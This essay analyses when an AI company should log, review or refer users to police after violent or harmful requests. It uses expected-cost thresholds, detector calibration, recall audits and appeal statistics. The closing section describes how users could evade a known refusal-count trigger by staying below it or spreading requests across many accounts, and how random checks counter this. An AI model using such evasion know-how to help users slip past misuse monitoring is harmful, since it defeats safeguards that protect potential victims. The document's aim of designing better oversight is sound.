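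### A low threshold or a high one

The weakest part of the standard that OpenAI applied in June 2025 is the requirement that an attack be imminent, because it rules out a report during the period when the police have the most time to prevent the attack. The requirement makes sense for emergency calls, where officers have to leave at once, but people who carry out mass shootings often plan them well in advance. In the FBI's 2018 study of 63 active shooters in the United States, 77% of the 34 whose planning period could be established had planned for a week or more. More than half of the 63 had revealed their intentions to someone.

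The police may also know things that the company doesn't. The Associated Press reports that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had a history of mental health contacts with the RCMP, and she had told ChatGPT that she had access to firearms. Neither fact proves much alone, but an officer who knew both might have visited the family. Canadian police can also ask a court for a warrant to seize guns from someone who may be dangerous. Nobody can know whether a referral would have led to either step, or whether the effect would have lasted eight months.

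However, most people who reveal violent intentions never act on them. The FBI's figure is the share of shooters who revealed their intentions beforehand. The share of people who reveal such intentions and go on to shoot someone is far smaller. Lowering the threshold for reporting therefore adds far more reports of innocent people than of attackers.

Some of those people would be harmed. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before an appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs, the company reported him, and the police investigated him for child abuse. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account, according to the *New York Times*. A police visit can also turn violent, particularly if officers expect a gunman and find somebody in a mental health crisis. In an extreme case in 2017, police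 in Kansas shot dead an unarmed man at his door after a hoax caller reported a killing there.

Frequent reporting can make the people society most wants to hear from less willing to talk, as it did at the Maryland clinic where patients stopped disclosing abuse. In a 2014 comparison of US states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws obliging therapists to warn of dangerous patients had raised homicides by 5%, possibly because patients say less and therapists avoid risky patients. The estimate is fragile because states differ in many ways that affect murder rates, but it is a reason not to assume that compulsory reporting must save lives.

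A report also achieves little if its recipients don't know what to do with it. Between 2019 and 2021, professionals in England referred one boy three times to Prevent, the government's programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. The first referral followed his searches about school shootings on a school computer. Prevent closed the case each time, partly because he had no clear ideology. In July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. Referrals then rose to 8,778 in the year to March 2025, up 27% on the year before. The failure in the boy's case came after he was referred, and more referrals make it harder to give each one enough attention.

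Hindsight makes the high threshold for reporting look worse than it is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable the outcome was. In a 1996 study, Susan and Gary LaBine asked people to judge a therapist's handling of a possibly dangerous patient. Those who learned that the patient had become violent were more likely to call the therapist negligent, although the therapist acted the same way in every version.

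Public evidence in a court case is selected in the same way. The families' lawyers quote the worst exchanges, while OpenAI points to more than 10,000 messages that mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff. In June 2025, reviewers had this account among many other flagged accounts, without either side's selection of messages. The public has seen only this one account.

Suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts in a year over violence, and five of the account holders will go on to attack someone. Under its referral rule, the company reports 200 of the accounts to the police, including three of those five. When one of the other two attacks, people will read that person's account and ask how the company missed it. They won't read the 4,798 unreported accounts whose holders never attacked anyone, many of which may look just as alarming. Referring all 5,000 would have caught both missed attackers,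 but it would also have sent police to 4,798 more harmless people.

The evidence supports requiring a credible threat for every report and using imminence only to decide how fast the police need to act. If a reviewer finds that a user has stated an intention to kill, has access to weapons and rejects the innocent explanation, the company shouldn't need to know the date of a planned attack before reporting it. It could send such a case to police officers who specialise in assessing threats, instead of to an emergency line. The referral should include both sides of the conversation, any earlier banned accounts and the reviewers' doubts. The threshold for credibility depends on weighing the harm of reporting a harmless user against the harm of failing to report a dangerous one. Refusals could help a reviewer decide, for instance by showing that the user kept asking for the same practical help,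 but the company shouldn't refer a case to the police on refusals alone.

OpenAI has said it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police, but so would any rule that is loose enough, including one that refers everybody. The company could apply its new criteria to all the accounts it banned over violence in June 2025 and publish how many it would now refer. If the number is 20, the old threshold was probably too strict, but if it is 2,000, the police would have had to search all of those referrals for one future killer.

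## Where should the thresholds for logging, review and reporting lie?

A company should take the next step when the harm it expects to prevent outweighs the harm it expects to do to an innocent person, plus the cost of the work. Each threshold is therefore a probability that the account's owner means harm, and harsher steps need a higher one. Under the assumptions used here, having someone read the account is worthwhile above about 2%, and reporting the owner to the police is worthwhile above about 20%.

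### The rule for one step

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful. L is the loss the step would avert if the case is harmful, C is the harm it would do if the case is harmless, and R is the cost of carrying it out. The step is worth taking when:

pL > (1 − p)C + R

Collecting the terms in p gives p(L + C) > C + R, so the condition becomes:

p > (C + R) / (C + L)

If R is small enough to ignore, the threshold is C/(C + L), which is 1/51 (about 2%) when L is fifty times C and 1/5 (20%) when L is four times C.

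Medical researchers derived the same rule for when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, though doctors have not widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting L for B and C for H gives C/(C + L).

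Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applies the idea to classifiers and points out that it can be right to act on a suspicion that is probably false. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, which is easy to do with L. If an attack would do 1,000 units of damage and a review would prevent one such attack in ten, L is 100, not 1,000.

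### The 1,040 accounts

In the invented service, the rule of three similar refusals flagged about 1,040 accounts a week, of which 40 (3.8%) were harmful. If L is fifty times C, this share is high enough that someone should review the flagged accounts. It is far below the 20% needed for a police referral, so the company shouldn't report them based on the refusals.

A careful review might take half an hour instead of the five minutes assumed earlier. Reviewing all 1,040 accounts would then take 520 hours a week, the work of 13 full-time staff, so R may no longer be negligible. With these figures, review is worthwhile only if half an hour of staff time costs less than about 0.96 times C, the harm of a stranger reading an innocent person's conversations.

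The next table changes one assumption at a time. The fourth column shows how many times larger than C the loss L must be to justify review, ignoring R. This ratio equals the number of harmless accounts for each harmful one.

| Assumption | Accounts flagged | Share harmful | L must exceed C by a factor of | Review hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,040 | 3.8% | 25 | 520 |
| Detector finds 20 harmful accounts, not 40 | 1,020 | 2.0% | 50 | 510 |
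| Harmful accounts are ten times rarer | 1,004 | 0.4% | 250 | 502 |
| Harmless people show the pattern ten times as often | 10,040 | 0.4% | 250 | 5,020 |
| Harmless people show it a tenth as often | 140 | 29% | 2.5 | 70 |

At a ratio of fifty, review is clearly worthwhile in the first and last rows, breaks even in the second, and is not worthwhile in the other two. A company would have to measure how often harmless people show the pattern before relying on this result.

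The police threshold is just as open to doubt. If a review and a referral would avert the same loss, ratios of 50 for review and 4 for referral imply that a needless police visit is only 12.5 times as bad as a needless review. Someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad would set the police threshold at 67%. For a planned massacre, L could be hundreds of times the harm of a needless visit, which would put the threshold below 1%. A single police threshold for every kind of case is therefore hard to defend.

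An average can also hide cases that don't belong in the queue. If 500 of the 1,040 accounts had only asked for song lyrics and none of the 500 was harmful, removing them from the queue would save 250 hours a week and raise the harmful share of the rest to 7.4%.

### Why a person should read the account before anyone calls the police

A review is useful mainly because it can change what the company does next. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes the same situation in medicine, where a doctor can treat, do nothing, or order a test first. The paper derives two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between.

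The same calculation works for referrals. If the harm from one needless referral is 1 unit, a correct referral averts 4 units. A needless review does 0.08 units of harm, because L is fifty times the harm from a needless review. We ignore staff time and assume, as in an earlier example, that reviewers pass on 90% of harmful accounts and 2% of harmless ones.

- Reviewing is better than doing nothing when 0.9 × 4p > (0.02 + 0.08)(1 − p), which is true above 2.7%.
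- Referring without review is better than reviewing first when 4p − (1 − p) > 3.6p − 0.1(1 − p), which is true above 69%.

The flagged accounts, at 3.8%, fall between the two thresholds. After review, the company would have 36 harmful accounts and 20 harmless ones, so 64% would be harmful, well above the 20% threshold. The reviewer's mistakes raise the lower threshold from 2% to 2.7%, and less accurate reviewers would raise it further.

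Google DeepMind uses two thresholds in a similar way to save compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-compute probe that decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, and used the language model for only about 8% of requests. An AI company could have human reviewers check only the cases the language model can't settle.

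### When there aren't enough reviewers

If the company has six reviewers who can each handle 60 accounts a week, they can review 360 of the 1,040. Pramod and colleagues treat this kind of limit as a fixed cap on false alarms and look for the threshold that catches as many harmful cases as possible within it. The company should rank accounts by how much harm a review is likely to prevent, so an account with a 1% chance of involving a bomb plot may come before one with a 10% chance of involving petty fraud.

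If the first account left unread has a 3% chance of being harmful, which is above the 2% threshold, the company has a good reason to hire another reviewer, who would cover 60 more such accounts, about two of them harmful. If that chance is only 0.5%, the company already has enough reviewers, and some of them could review requests that the model answered instead.

### Different thresholds for different harms

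The ratios in this table are invented, but the order is easier to defend than the numbers.

| Kind of case | L as a multiple of C | Review above | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request about biological weapons | 1,000 | 0.1% | One success could kill thousands, so a small chance outweighs a needless review |
| Request about violence | 50 | 2% | Lives may be at stake, and a reader can look for a named victim or access to weapons |
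| Request about fraud | 10 | 9% | The losses are mostly money, which victims can sometimes recover, so waiting for more evidence costs less |
| Request for insults | 1 | 50% | The refusal has already prevented most of the harm, so a count is usually enough |
| Blocked action by an agent | No fixed multiple | About R/L | The check usually accuses nobody, so C is close to zero and staff time sets the threshold |

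Suppose a five-minute check on an agent costs $5 and would prevent $5,000 of damage if the agent was about to delete the wrong files. The check is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 0.1%. C is higher if the check intrudes on someone's privacy, as reading a customer's code can, or interrupts their work by pausing the agent.

Logging should have the lowest threshold because storing a record usually does less harm than having someone read it. In the invented service, one refused account in 1,250 is harmful, so keeping the wording of every refused request is justified only if L is at least about 1,250 times C. That ratio may be reasonable for a record that few people can open and that is deleted after 30 days. Keeping records longer or letting more people open them raises C, while L rises only if investigators still use old records. For insults, the company could keep the count and delete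 the wording.

### From a probability to a detector's setting

Most detectors produce a score, which is easy to mistake for p. Suppose a classifier trained on examples, half of them harmful, gives an account a 90% chance of being harmful. If one account in 100,000 on the service is harmful, Elkan's correction for the different base rate lowers that chance to about 1 in 11,000.

The company must also decide what counts as one case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a detector with a 5% false alarm rate per event has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent events. If reviewers handle whole accounts, the company should measure false alarms per account.

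Gao calculates that a company needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a detector flags no more than 5% of such cases. The same formula gives about 30,000 cases for a rate of one in 10,000, the figure in the invented example. Even a carefully chosen threshold may give a different false alarm rate on new data. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20%.

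Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by giving each error rate a weight. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks 2. Because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, one missed attack can still count for far more than one false alarm. If there were 100,000 harmless users for each attacker, weights of 50 and 5 would imply that missing one attacker is about 10,000 times as bad as flagging one harmless user.

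Thresholds also need checking separately for each category. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that scores messages for harm and recommends an action. For gambling, the scores separated harmful messages from harmless ones perfectly, but the recommended action missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. The fault was in how the service turned scores into actions, so a better classifier would not have helped.

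### Checking what the threshold misses

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of missed cases. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple keyword filter for toxic comments. It classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones.

To estimate recall, reviewers have to look for harmful cases among those the system did not flag. Random sampling is inefficient when such cases are rare. Wei and colleagues recommend using a classifier to sort the unflagged material into groups by score, labelling a small sample from each, and taking more from the groups where the answer is least certain. People still make the final judgement, so a poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate. In their tests, the best version saved up to half the labelling needed for random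 sampling.

The 60 harmful accounts that the three-refusal rule misses in the invented service are spread very unevenly.

| Unflagged accounts | Number | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar refusals | 9,000 | 17 | 1 in 530 |
| Refusals, but no two similar | 90,000 | 23 | 1 in 3,900 |
| No refusals | 9.9 million | 20 | 1 in 495,000 |

A sample of 1,000 accounts from the first group would contain about two harmful ones on average, while one from the last group would almost certainly contain none. Even if reviewers check 3,000 random unflagged accounts and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is harmful, so a service this size could still have up to about 10,000 harmful accounts.

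These audits are much more useful for common harms such as fraud. For rare harms, the company also needs planted test cases and a record of every missed case it later learns about from police, victims or outside researchers. It should also take into account the loss of privacy from the audit, since nearly everyone whose account it samples is innocent.

### Checking whether escalation works

The company should record whether the user behind each alert meant harm, had an innocent reason or was misread, and what action followed. It can then calculate precision for each rule. Suppose one rule raises 400 alerts and correctly identifies two harmful users, while another raises 20 and identifies five. Together they have a precision of 1.7%, below the 2% threshold, but the second rule's precision is 25%. The company should therefore keep the second rule and tighten the first or use it only for logging.

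A rule that never leads to action is a candidate for retirement, but only after it has raised enough alerts. If 2% of a rule's alerts are harmful, there is a 13% chance that the first 100 contain no harmful case, and about a 5% chance that the first 150 contain none. For a biological weapons rule with a threshold of 0.1%, the company would need to see about 3,000 alerts with no harmful case to reach the same 5%. Retiring rules that rarely raise alerts would also save little work. Teuwen and Zambon found that about 80% of the security rules that triggered at all raised less than one alert a day. One rule last updated in 2014 caused almost no work and still detected a malware infection, though the malware was of a different kind from the one the rule was named after.

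Successful appeals give a minimum count of mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by researchers at Meta, gives the example of a platform that removes a million items, aims for an error rate of at most 3%, and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. By its own decisions, the platform's error rate is at least 4.7%, so it missed its target. It could have met the target only if more than 36% of the successful appeals should have been rejected. The minimum holds even though people who appeal are unrepresentative, because mistakes that nobody appeals can only add to the count.

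The comparison works only if the company matches each reversal to the decision it reversed. A ban imposed in June and lifted in August should be counted with June's bans. A fall in successful appeals doesn't prove that the company's decisions improved, because the company can also lower the number by rejecting more appeals. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar argument about recall. If a company correctly caught 80 harmful accounts in a period and later confirmed that it had missed 20, its recall was at most 80%.

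The EU already requires some of these figures from online platforms. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* has required platforms to collect data in a common format since July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues note that the template covers the precision and recall of automated removals and the method used to produce those figures. Platforms don't have to announce a target in advance, so one can report a high error rate without breaking any promise. An AI company that set its own target and audit size before looking at the results would be easier to hold to account.

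### If nobody can measure the harms

Every threshold implies guesses about L and C, so they are unavoidable, though a critic could say that the formula only makes them look precise. A company that reviews accounts at a 1% chance of harm is acting as if L were at least 99 times C, even if nobody wrote that down. Elkan points out that costs needn't be in money and that multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the best decision, so the company has to judge only how bad one mistake is compared with the other.

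People can also use this calculation without putting a price on a life or on privacy, because they only need to judge whether L is more than 25 times C. If it is, reviewing the 1,040 accounts is justified. Someone who thinks L is 100 times C and someone who thinks it is 1,000 times C can therefore agree to review them.

The objection is stronger when the ratio is close to the limit, or when the people choosing it don't bear the harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients weigh the harms of treatment differently from its benefits, which moves the threshold. If users thought a needless review was twice as bad as the company assumed, the threshold would rise from 2% to 3.8%, and reviewing the 1,040 accounts would do as much harm as good. A company that sets the ratio by itself has reason to exaggerate L because, as with police referrals, a missed attack hurts it more than a needless review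 does. Publishing the ratio would let users and regulators challenge it.

### If people learn where the threshold is

Someone who knows that three similar refusals in a week lead to a review can stop after two. Teuwen and Zambon similarly warn that in network security, attackers who know a rule's exceptions may be able to disguise themselves as one of those exceptions. The company can publish its precision, estimated recall and appeal results without revealing the exact trigger, but persistent attackers may still discover the trigger by testing several accounts.

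Random checks make it riskier to stay just below the limit. If reviewers skimmed 5% of the accounts that had two similar refusals in a given week, they would look at about 450 accounts a week, which would take 37 hours at five minutes each. Someone who stayed at two refusals a week for ten weeks would have about a 40% chance of being checked. The checks would also help the company estimate how many harmful accounts its rule misses.

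Even a known threshold limits careful attackers, because staying under it with two attempts a week gives them fewer chances to find a wording that works. The limit is much weaker against someone with 50 accounts, unless the company also compares requests across accounts.
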